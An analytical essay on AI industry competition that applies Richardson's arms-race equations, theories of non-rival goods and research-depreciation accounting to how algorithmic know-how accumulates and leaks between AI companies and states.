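# Algorithmic know-how as a shared and leaking stock of knowledge in AI competition

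## Arms race equations and what changes when the stock is knowledge

An arms race is a lasting rivalry in which each side acquires military capability because the other does. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist, began the best-known model of the process while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Politicians and commentators now also call competition in artificial intelligence an arms race, in which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and behind them the United States and China, compete to build the most capable systems. Much of what these competitors accumulate is knowledge of how to design, train and run AI models, or know-how for short. Unlike warheads, know-how leaks to rivals through published papers, through people who change jobs and through the models themselves. How this leakage alters the kind of competition Richardson modelled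 depends on the assumptions in his equations.

### Richardson's two equations

Let K1 be the first side's stock and K2 the second's. When both sides share the same constants, the model reads:

dK1/dt = g + k·K2 − a·K1

dK2/dt = g + k·K1 − a·K2

The left-hand side of each equation is the yearly growth of a stock. The constant g, which Richardson called grievance, covers any build-up that would happen even if neither side owned anything, such as build-up driven by old hostility between states or a company's wish for profit. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly a side raises its effort in response to the rival's stock. With k = 0.3, a side adds three units a year for every ten units its rival holds. The restraint coefficient a measures how strongly a side's own stock holds back its growth. Richardson had fatigue and expense in mind, but Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson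 Arms Race Model*, points out that the same term could equally stand for bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a side moves towards a level it wants. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, assumed that all people share the same motives but let the constants differ between nations.

Adding the two equations gives the behaviour of the combined stock S = K1 + K2:

dS/dt = 2g − (a − k)·S

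If k is smaller than a, the combined stock settles at 2g/(a − k), and its distance from that level shrinks at the yearly rate a − k. If k is larger than a, the combined stock grows exponentially. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the lead D = K1 − K2:

dD/dt = −(a + k)·D

An arms race can be stable in two senses. Level stability means that the two sides' combined stock settles instead of growing without limit. Gap stability means that a lead shrinks over time.

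This example uses k = 0.3 and a = 0.5, with illustrative values of 10 units a year for g and starting stocks of 20 and 10 units for the two sides. The combined stock approaches 100 units exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the lead shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.8 a year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Combined | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
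| 2 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 53.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 74.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 90.5 | 0.0 |

The lead halves about every ten months, while the remaining distance to 100 takes three and a half years to halve. The lead shrinks quickly because the follower has more to react to than the leader does, and the leader carries the heavier burden. If k rises to 0.6, the combined stock runs away at a rate of 0.1 a year, but the lead shrinks even faster than before, at 1.1 a year, so a runaway race can be very close. In this symmetric model, the lead shrinks whenever a and k are positive, and it can widen only if a stock feeds its own growth strongly enough to make a + k negative.

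Real rivals rarely have the same coefficients. Suppose the sides have reaction coefficients k1 and k2 and restraint coefficients a1 and a2. One extra unit on side 2 raises side 1's equilibrium level by k1/a1 units, and each of those units raises side 2's equilibrium level by k2/a2. The increases shrink with each round if k1·k2 is smaller than a1·a2. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the same condition from the roots of the system. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) states it as the product of the "economic self-restraint" coefficients exceeding the product of the "mutual fear" coefficients. The race can therefore settle even if one side's reaction coefficient exceeds its restraint coefficient. For example, it settles with k1 = 0.6, k2 = 0.3 and both restraint coefficients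 at 0.5, because k1·k2 is 0.18 and a1·a2 is 0.25.

Faria and Martynyuk also show that a balance that passes this test can still become unstable if the sides react slowly. In their model, both sides respond to stocks as they stood some time earlier, and stability fails once that delay exceeds a threshold. For two identical sides, the threshold is π/(2(a + k)), a little under two years at the values in the table. The gap between the sides becomes unstable first. The follower overshoots, the former leader responds too late and too strongly, and the lead swings back and forth by growing amounts.

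It is uncertain how well these equations describe real arms races. Richardson tested the symmetric version on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase plotted against the total was close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73, so on this reading k exceeded a by 0.73 a year and the race had no stable level. But the line rests on only four points. Smith adds that exponential growth could just as well come from processes inside each country, with no reaction to the rival, and that later statistical studies found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan fitted better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relation then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became nuclear powers.

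Richardson was also modest about the equations, calling them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are most useful for working out which assumption produces which result. Stable arms levels do not guarantee peace because, as Smith notes, the stability of the equations is different from the strategic stability of a military balance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) already applies two coupled equations of Richardson's family to AI, modelling a contest between offensive and defensive capability with a boundary that separates containment from runaway.

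### What an AI competitor accumulates

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights, and training adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the result with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Anyone who has the resulting weights can run the model without repeating the training.

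A competitor builds up compute (chips, electricity and machine time), data, staff, know-how and finished weights. Most of the money goes to compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Smaller firms also spend most of their money on compute. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on compute for research and development and $72 million on staff, according to Epoch AI.

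Much of that research compute, however, goes toward producing knowledge. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs that produced released models accounted for about 10% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024 (some $500 million out of $5 billion), and for 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released. A large part of this work consists of finding out which ideas succeed.

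Know-how matters so much because it acts like extra compute. Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a given test score, and a better method reaches the same score with 250. A company that owns 1,000 units can now do what used to take 4,000. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute, which is the compute a company has multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calculates its yearly growth across the industry by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold a year.

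The third factor is the least certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, but its results for three separate model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published figures from threefold to sixtyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. For comparison, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Even the low estimates make know-how a major part of what competitors are building, but the spread is too wide to support an exact split between ideas and hardware.

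Analysts usually count any improvement that extra compute cannot explain as algorithmic progress, which includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of this measured progress. A dataset is a separate asset from the know-how used to select and generate its data, and a rival may obtain one without the other.

The benefit of a good method also depends on how much compute its user has. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability rises in proportion to the quality of algorithms, A, only while training compute, T, is larger than A. Beyond that point, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms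 become. If reality is anywhere near this case, the same leaked idea is worth far more to a rival with many chips than to one with few.

### Warheads and know-how

Richardson's model does not cover leakage, even though each side's equation includes the rival's stock. The term k·K2 represents side 1's decision to buy more of its own stock when it sees what side 2 has. Unlike a missile, know-how held by one side can also add directly to the other side's stock. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives this as an example of leaders speeding up their pursuers.

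Reaction and leakage can be very hard to tell apart. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. Competitors redirected their research towards it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek was reacting to a rival, but it had also learned something from that rival that it had not paid to discover. In an equation, both effects would appear as a positive multiple of the rival's stock, so they cannot be separated using growth figures alone. Budgets may help distinguish them, because a reaction requires spending that a leak at least partly avoids.

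In Richardson's setting, copying also costs about as much as building. A country that wants to match a hundred warheads has to make a hundred warheads. Many users can share the same know-how at once, so a follower may spend much less than the leader. Denain and Wu reason that a company that learns from the frontier should be able to skip experiments and put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share of 23% fits that expectation but Z.ai's 12% does not, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Some technical knowledge also hardly leaks. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody has fully written down.

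Easy copying also creates a problem for the linear form of the equations. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) argued that Richardson's model assumes constant or diminishing returns in weapons production, whereas software and electronics bring increasing returns. A race can then have several stable equilibria, some better for both sides than others, and arms control could move the rivals from a worse one to a better one. Linear equations like those above have at most one isolated equilibrium, so they cannot represent such a move. They remain useful for working out the direction of a small change's effect, but are less useful for predicting where a long race ends.

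The remaining difference is maintenance. Arsenals need crews, repairs and replacements, and the cost rises with the size of the arsenal, which is one reason a is positive. A training method needs no such upkeep. The growth of know-how is still restrained by the strain of paying for research, c, and by depreciation, δ, the rate at which older know-how loses size or value, so a = c + δ. If weaker restraint lowered a from 0.5 to 0.2 in the numerical case, with k still at 0.3, the combined stock would grow at a rate of 0.1 a year instead of settling. The lead would still shrink, but at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

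Compute is more like warheads than ideas, because two companies cannot use the same chip at the same time and a second data centre costs about as much as the first. It is also slow to build. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. A delay of that length destabilised the earlier numerical example, but the constants in that example are illustrative, so the match proves nothing about actual companies.

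### Companies and states

The sides in an AI race can be companies, or states with the companies under them. There are more than two companies, and if three identical ones each react to both of the others, the condition for level stability tightens from k < a to 2k < a. At k = 0.3 and a = 0.5, any two of them alone would stabilize, but the levels of all three together grow without limit at a rate of 0.1 a year. Smith mentions that three countries could likewise be unstable together even if every pair were stable. A company that reacts only to its strongest rival would avoid this extra pressure. Whether AI companies react to all their rivals or only to the strongest is an empirical question.

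A method that several of a state's companies share counts only once toward the state's know-how, so the effect of a leak depends on where it goes. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, know-how may spread between the two companies while the American position relative to China hardly changes, or even improves, because more American chips now run the better method. A paper on the open web narrows both the gap between the companies and the gap between the countries.

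Know-how leaks between countries by different routes than it does within one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. Papers and model outputs cross borders more easily. Export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A leak to a domestic rival with comparable compute can therefore do more to close a gap than the same leak to a foreign company that lacks the compute to use it.

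## What kind of good know-how is

A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, as with a chip that can serve only one company at a time. It is non-rival if one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else, as with a training method that two data centres can use on the same day. A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, separated the two properties because rivalry depends only on the technology, whereas excludability also depends on the law. A software firm, for example, can protect its code by encrypting it or by suing people who copy it. Some rival goods are hard to exclude people from, such as a parking space that costs more to police than it is worth. Basic science is a public good, meaning that it is non-rival and open to all. Romer described commercial technology as a non-rival good that its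 owner can partly withhold.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, had already explained why owners can withhold information only in part. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it at little or no cost, so a single sale can end the seller's monopoly. Owners who keep it in-house still lose some of it, because using it in production reveals part of it and employees take it to other firms. Patents offer only limited protection. Suppose an inventor's tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. The inventor could charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, but a second inventor who then tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and patent law can hardly cover that use. DeepSeek did something similar to the second inventor when it turned to reasoning models after the release of o1.

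Know-how is also hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Arrow also argued that because an extra user costs nothing, efficient use calls for free distribution, but free distribution gives nobody a reason to pay for the research. A leak therefore puts existing know-how to wider use but weakens the motive to produce more.

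### Romer's replication argument

Non-rivalry lets a firm double its output by doubling only its rival inputs, as Romer showed with an example about disk drives. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, which hold 2 million megabytes in total. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes.) To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers. Both factories can use the same design, so output rises to 4 million megabytes without any more design work.

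Now suppose the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design and obtained a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With twice the design work, twice the factories and twice the workers, it makes 200,000 drives holding 6 million megabytes. It has doubled every input and tripled its output. If A is the design, X the rival inputs, F the output and λ any number above one, then:

F(A, λX) = λ·F(A, X)

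F(λA, λX) > λ·F(A, X)

Economists call the second line increasing returns to scale, and it creates a problem for competitive markets. If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue covers the factory and wages but leaves nothing for the engineers who designed the drive. A firm that pays for research out of profit must charge more than that, so it needs at least some power to exclude others from using the design.

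The same arithmetic applies to effective compute. If the company with 1,000 units and a fourfold method doubles its compute, its effective compute rises from 4,000 to 8,000 units. Doubling the multiplier as well raises it to 16,000. Without the extra compute, doubling the multiplier would add 4,000 units for this company, but 40,000 for a company with ten times the chips and the same method. The improvement need not cost the larger company any more to discover, so large companies have more to gain from research, at least while they can keep the results to themselves.

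### Compute, weights and researchers

Know-how is easily confused with related assets, but they differ in whether several parties can use them at once and in what keeps others from using them.

| Good | Can two companies use it at once? | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No | Physical possession, export controls |
| Weights | Yes, if each has compute to run them | Computer security |
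| Written know-how | Yes | Secrecy, until someone publishes or leaks it |
| A researcher's time | No | An employment contract |
| A researcher's unwritten skill | Only after others have learned it | The effort of teaching it |

A model's weights are a file, and any number of companies could run copies of it. Most leading American companies keep the file secret and sell access to the model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Companies have so far kept weights secret more successfully than ideas, which rivals can often infer from a product or a paper.

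The law gives know-how some protection. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), trade secrecy has become the default way to protect algorithms and source code, but it does not cover information that others already know or can readily work out. Proving that a rival took a secret is also difficult. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

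Companies nevertheless seem to keep a good deal of know-how to themselves. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress common to all developers reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5. Lasting differences between developers were sometimes larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. These multiples also reflect better datasets and stronger models used as teachers, so they do not measure know-how alone. These differences mattered much less among the best-performing models, where compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

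A researcher is harder to classify. Their time is rival, because they can't work for OpenAI and Anthropic at once. A fact they know, such as which setting keeps a large training run stable, is non-rival, because both companies can apply it. Romer classed the ability to add as rival, because it is tied to one person's body and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Whether a researcher's know-how is non-rival, like a design, or rival, like the ability to add, depends on whether the researcher can write it down.

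### Written and tacit knowledge

Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to recognise it in a patient by practising at the bedside under a teacher. Instruction helps, but the pupil still has to discover by his own effort something the teacher was unable to say.

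Knowledge of this sort is called tacit, as opposed to explicit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* applies the distinction to nuclear weapons, using definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it impersonally. Tacit knowledge is knowledge they have not put into that form, and perhaps cannot. It therefore travels mainly with the people who have it, and job moves are an important way it spreads.

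Training a large model probably involves both. A paper can give the architecture and the settings, but an engineer who senses from the first hours of a run that it will fail is closer to Polanyi's diagnostician. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for company, release date and compute, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The spread might be narrower if companies could write down their best practice and apply it everywhere. But some models serve special purposes that the test does not measure, so the spread is weak evidence for tacit skill.

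The boundary can also move. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes how experts make themselves replaceable when they correct a model's mistakes. Each correction becomes training data, which turns experience that only one person could use into a non-rival asset that the company can keep from others. An expert who refuses gains little if another expert with similar experience accepts the company's fee.

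### Four hard cases

A published method can be free for anyone to use and still mainly benefit companies with large computing clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the efficiency gains in language models up to 2023. They attributed 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both methods are non-rival, and because they were published, nobody can exclude a small company from using them. But a small company gets little out of them because it lacks chips, which are a rival good. This disadvantage may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they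 were scaling up. Research under a tight compute budget might have found different ones.

A rival could copy a laboratory's code repository overnight. Something close to this happened in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the leak exposed more than 512,000 lines, and people had made over 40,000 copies before Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic still had every line, so the code was as non-rival as Romer's design. But Anthropic could no longer exclude others from the code, and the law restored only part of that control. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*, pointed out that takedown notices worked against copies of the code but not against a fresh rewrite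 in another programming language. Claude Code is a product built around a model, so its source is less sensitive than the code that trains one. Even a thief who took training code would need some chips and some unwritten judgement about which settings matter to make use of it, and the files would supply neither.

**A list of failed experiments** contains no method that works, but it is information in Arrow's sense, an observation that changes people's estimates of what is likely. Suppose one of ten candidate methods works and each takes one unit of compute to test. A company that tries them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average to find it, while a company that already knows six of the failures needs 2.5. Denain and Wu estimate that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, so the savings could be large. The list is non-rival and also unusually easy to keep secret,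 because a method that nobody uses leaves no trace in a product. However, if a method's benefit depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, a failure in a small experiment may mislead a company with a bigger cluster.

Human researchers' tacit skill is scarce because each person has to acquire it anew. An AI researcher's skill is stored in its weights, where people cannot read it as instructions but can copy it by copying the file. Someone who stole the weights could therefore get overnight the know-how that a competitor now spends years acquiring by hiring people. This skill is both tacit and non-rival, a combination that Romer's contrast between a design and a trained person leaves out. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds an economic model on this difference. In the model, human expertise is in fixed supply and earns a premium, while a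 company can reproduce AI expertise for the price of the compute. Copies of one model can also pass on their complete working state, whereas people lose detail when they hand work to a colleague. In practice, AI teams lose context too, and the paper cites a 2025 study in which they failed on 41–87% of tasks, partly for this reason. Each running copy also occupies chips, so an AI researcher's working time remains rival.

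### Can non-rival knowledge be an armament?

One could argue from these definitions that AI competition is no arms race at all, as far as know-how is concerned:

1. An armament is something that one side builds up at the other's expense.
2. Know-how is non-rival, so a side that copies it takes nothing away from the owner.
3. An owner who has lost nothing is no worse off.
4. Both sides can therefore build up know-how without expense to either, and it is not an armament.

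The argument fails at its third step. Know-how has value in use, which is what the owner can do with it, and it may also have value as an advantage, which is what the owner can do that a rival cannot. Copying destroys the advantage but leaves the value in use intact. For example, a victim of weight theft still has the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such a theft could wipe out years of technological lead.

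Let u be the value of each unit of know-how in use and v the value of each unit of lead. Side 1's position is then worth

W1 = u·K1 + v·(K1 − K2)

and side 2's position has the same form with the stocks exchanged. Take a leader with 20 units and a follower with 10, and set u at 1 and v at 2. The leader's position is worth 40 and the follower's −10. If the follower copies everything it lacks, both have 20 units and both positions are worth 20. The leader has lost 20 without losing any knowledge, the follower has gained 30, and the total has risen from 30 to 40. With u at zero, copying would only move value from one side to the other. With v at zero, the leader would lose nothing and the argument above would hold.

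In the market for AI models, the two values can be far apart. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models easily. A version's weights never change, so it answers as well after a year as on its first day. Yet the median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of the share these versions lost. Because the market was growing so fast, the median frontier version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before, or 39% less under a different definition of the frontier. Customers were still using it after its developer had lost the lead. The study covers finished models overtaken by better ones rather than know-how that was copied, but both lose value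 because rivals improve while the asset itself stays the same.

The second step of the argument is also true of warheads, since a country that builds a hundred of them takes none from its rival but still cancels the rival's advantage. If the reasoning were sound, it would therefore show that warheads are not armaments either. Know-how differs only in how cheaply a rival can match it. Arbel and Tokson reject the race metaphor partly for that reason, but they reach a weaker conclusion than the argument does. They think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other competitive industry.

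A defender of the argument can reply that much know-how has little to do with competitive advantage. A hospital that uses a model to read scans is no worse off when a hospital abroad does the same. A test that catches dangerous behaviour before a model's release works just as well after competitors adopt it. Its inventor may even benefit, since an accident at one company could bring public anger or strict rules on all of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the loss of share was fast in programming, slow in role-play and absent in translation.

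This reply is more convincing for states than for companies. A country keeps the benefit of better medicine when its rivals have it too, but a company that sells medical AI loses its profit margin when competitors can offer the same product. The reply also assumes that civilian know-how can spread separately from other know-how. That is plausible for a safety test or a tool for reading scans, but a general training method improves both translation and cyberattacks, so whoever copies it for one purpose also has it for the other. For know-how that mainly helps attackers, u may even be negative, because each side becomes more exposed as the other learns. Copying then leaves the balance even but makes both sides less safe.

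## Counting know-how as a stock, and what depreciation means

Comparing how far one competitor's know-how is ahead of another's requires a way to measure it. Economists can't count methods like physical objects, and most research results never have a market price, so they usually add up a company's research spending and subtract an amount each year for depreciation. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, set out this approach and most of its problems.

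### A stock built from past spending

Griliches started from a production function, an equation that relates a company's output to its inputs:

Y = D·C^α·L^β·K^γ

Y is output, C is physical capital, L is labour, K is the knowledge stock and D is a constant. The full version also has a time trend and a random term. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. If K's exponent, γ, is 0.1, a 10% larger knowledge stock raises output by about 1%.

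For K, Griliches used a weighted sum of past research spending. The weights could take any shape, because research takes time to pay off. He expected the weights for commercial research to peak three to five years back, with little of the resulting knowledge still private after ten. He and his co-authors later used a simpler rule, as Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, recounts. It is the perpetual inventory rule, which economists also apply to machines and buildings:

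dK/dt = R − δ·K

The stock grows by the company's current research effort, R, and loses a fixed fraction, δ, of its size each year.

A stock built this way measures what went into research, so two companies that spend the same have the same stock even if one finds nothing. Griliches admitted that it was "quite presumptuous" to combine patents, blueprints and people's skills in one number, but pointed out that national accounts also add up things as different as wheat and haircuts. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) says that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, includes unsuccessful projects because they also generate useful knowledge.

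If effort grows at a constant rate n, the size of the stock follows directly. Effort s years ago was e^(−ns) times today's, and e^(−δs) of it is left after depreciation. Adding up all past years gives

K = ∫₀^∞ R·e^(−ns)·e^(−δs) ds = R/(n + δ)

and research less than a year old makes up a share 1 − e^(−(n+δ)) of the total. The table compares an industry whose effort grows at 5% a year with one whose effort triples every year, which corresponds to n = 1.1.

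| Growth of effort | δ | Stock, in years of effort at today's rate | Share under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.15 | 5.0 | 18% |
| 5% a year | 0.30 | 2.9 | 30% |
| Tripling | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71% |
| Tripling | 0.30 | 0.7 | 75% |

AI is close to the tripling case. The cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. When spending grows this fast, the stock nearly tracks current spending, and δ hardly affects it. Doubling δ from 0.15 to 0.30 shrinks the slow-growing industry's stock by 43% but the booming industry's by only 11%. Even with perfect data on AI companies' stocks and spending, we could therefore learn little about δ until growth slows.

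By the same arithmetic, a company that matched the leader's spending for the past year, but did nothing before that, would have 71% of the leader's stock in the boom and only 18% in the slow-growing industry, even with no leaks. This probably overstates how easily money can replace experience, because the rule values each finding at its cost. It gives almost no weight to the transformer, which dates from 2017, when budgets were tiny by today's standards. A newcomer without the transformer would be much further behind than the spending totals suggest.

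### How economists estimate the rate

Most studies set δ at 15% a year, the figure Griliches settled on. Hall shows why this rarely causes trouble. When a company's research spending R grows at a steady rate n, the log of its knowledge stock K equals log R − log(n + δ). Changing δ then shifts log K by the same amount every year and leaves the estimate of γ unchanged. For the same reason, δ can't be estimated from such data. Companies' research budgets are very steady. Among the American manufacturers that Hall studied from 1974 to 2003, the variance of growth rates in research spending within companies was only about 4% of the variance in its level.

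One way around this is to use data on patent renewals. Owners in many countries must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force, so the age at which they stop paying indicates when the patent is no longer worth the fee. Li and Hall object that many inventions are never patented, and that renewals reveal little about the most valuable patents because the fees are low. The method would be especially weak for AI, where companies keep much of their know-how secret.

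Other methods infer depreciation from what research earns. Hall assumed that research brings companies the same net return as other investments of similar risk, so any return above this level must make up for depreciation. She estimated the return in two ways, from output, using a production function, and from stock prices, which reflect what investors will pay for accumulated research. For the same companies, the production function gave depreciation rates near zero, while stock prices gave rates between 20% and 40%. For makers of computers and scientific instruments, the production function gave −5% and stock prices gave 31%. A negative rate would mean that research gains value with age, which is hard to believe of computers in those decades.

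Li and Hall's own method models a company that spends on research until the last dollar brings in one dollar of expected future profit, in present value. Profits begin after two years and then fade at the rate δ, and each extra dollar of research adds less profit than the one before. The model takes the growth of sales and research from the data and assumes a return of 8.9% a year. Li and Hall estimated the two remaining unknowns, δ and the amount of research needed to raise profits by a given amount, from American industry data for 1987 to 2007.

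| Industry | Main estimate | Estimate in a sensitivity check | Estimate with another statistical technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30.8% | 40.0% | 33.5% |
| Computers and peripherals | 36.3% | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 28.4% | 31.3% |

All nine figures are above 15%, but the order of the industries is not reliable. The first two columns use the same stated assumptions but differ on whether software or computer research depreciates faster. The assumed return can matter even more. The main estimate for car makers was 73.3%, but it fell to 11.9% when Li and Hall assumed a return of 1%. Research that appears to depreciate fast may therefore have earned low returns from the start.

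Estimates of software depreciation also depend on what researchers take as a sign of lost value. *Measuring the depreciation of intangibles using Search Volume Data* (Poquiz, 2024) uses the decline in Google searches for software titles and estimates depreciation at 13.4–19.4% a year. Statistical agencies typically use 20–25%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the US national accounts apply rates of 16–22% to research in the industries AI developers would belong to.

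### Forgetting, obsolescence and imitation

Economists use "depreciation" of know-how to describe three different processes. A company can forget, for example when the only engineer who knew how to rescue a failing training run leaves without teaching a successor. Its methods can become obsolete because someone finds better ones. Rivals can also imitate its methods, so that the company no longer earns extra profit from knowing them. A depreciation rate of 30% therefore does not mean that software companies forget 30% of what they know every year.

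A company loses knowledge only by forgetting it. If its method becomes obsolete or is widely copied, the company can still do everything it could do before. Griliches regarded imitation as a loss to the owner and not to society, so he expected knowledge to depreciate more slowly for society than for a single company. Hall raises the same issue for national accounts in *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem*, citing a definition that counts the gradual leakage of information to competitors as a loss to the owner.

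Some evidence fits this expectation. In an earlier draft, Li and Hall estimated depreciation from both company and industry data, and the rates from company data were higher in most industries. They suggest this might reflect spillovers. When a finding leaks from one company to another, the first company loses profit, but the industry still has the finding. The evidence is weak because the two datasets cover different sets of companies, and the pattern did not hold for car makers or computer system design.

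Obsolescence is less clear-cut than imitation, because a new product can make knowledge about an old one redundant. Griliches imagined a company that invests 50% more than its predecessors to make a product 10% better. The investment can pay off, because customers switch and the company takes over most of its predecessors' profit. But society's useful knowledge has risen by only 10%. An accountant could correct for this by counting only part of the new investment or by writing off part of the old stock. Writing off old stock is reasonable if K is meant to measure society's useful knowledge, but the predecessors still know how to make the old product just as well.

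The difference between obsolescence and forgetting is unusually large in AI. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every six months, and the company with 1,000 units of compute and a fourfold method stops improving that method for a year. It still has 4,000 units of effective compute, but the best method is now sixteenfold and would give it 16,000. The company has forgotten nothing, yet its efficiency relative to the frontier has fallen by 75%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of the doubling time: six, seven and a half, and eight months. At eight months, the company would still have 35% of frontier efficiency after a year.

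Prices and sales show the same process in finished models. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula in which a version's share of revenue falls at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth of its competitors' capability. With their estimates, the formula predicts that a frontier version's share will fall by 2.78 log points in its first year, where a fall of one log point leaves about 37% of the original share. Their separate breakdown of actual market shares attributes a fall of 2.56 log points to competing products, including the developer's own later versions. The formula would predict no loss from this source if the alternatives stopped improving.

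### Counting the rival twice

In a company's own accounts, it makes sense to include all three processes in δ, because investors care about lost profit whatever its cause. But in a model that also tracks the rival's stock, only forgetting belongs in δ. Imitation already appears as growth in the rival's stock, and so does obsolescence when the better method comes from the rival. Including either in δ would count the same event twice.

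The example of the leader with 20 units and the follower with 10 shows how large the error can be. Each unit is worth 1 in use and each unit of lead adds 2, so the leader's position is worth 40. Suppose the follower copies 5 units during a year in which neither side does research or forgets anything. The lead falls from 10 to 5, and the value of the leader's position falls to 30. An economist who saw only the leader's accounts would report 25% depreciation and would be right about the company's loss.

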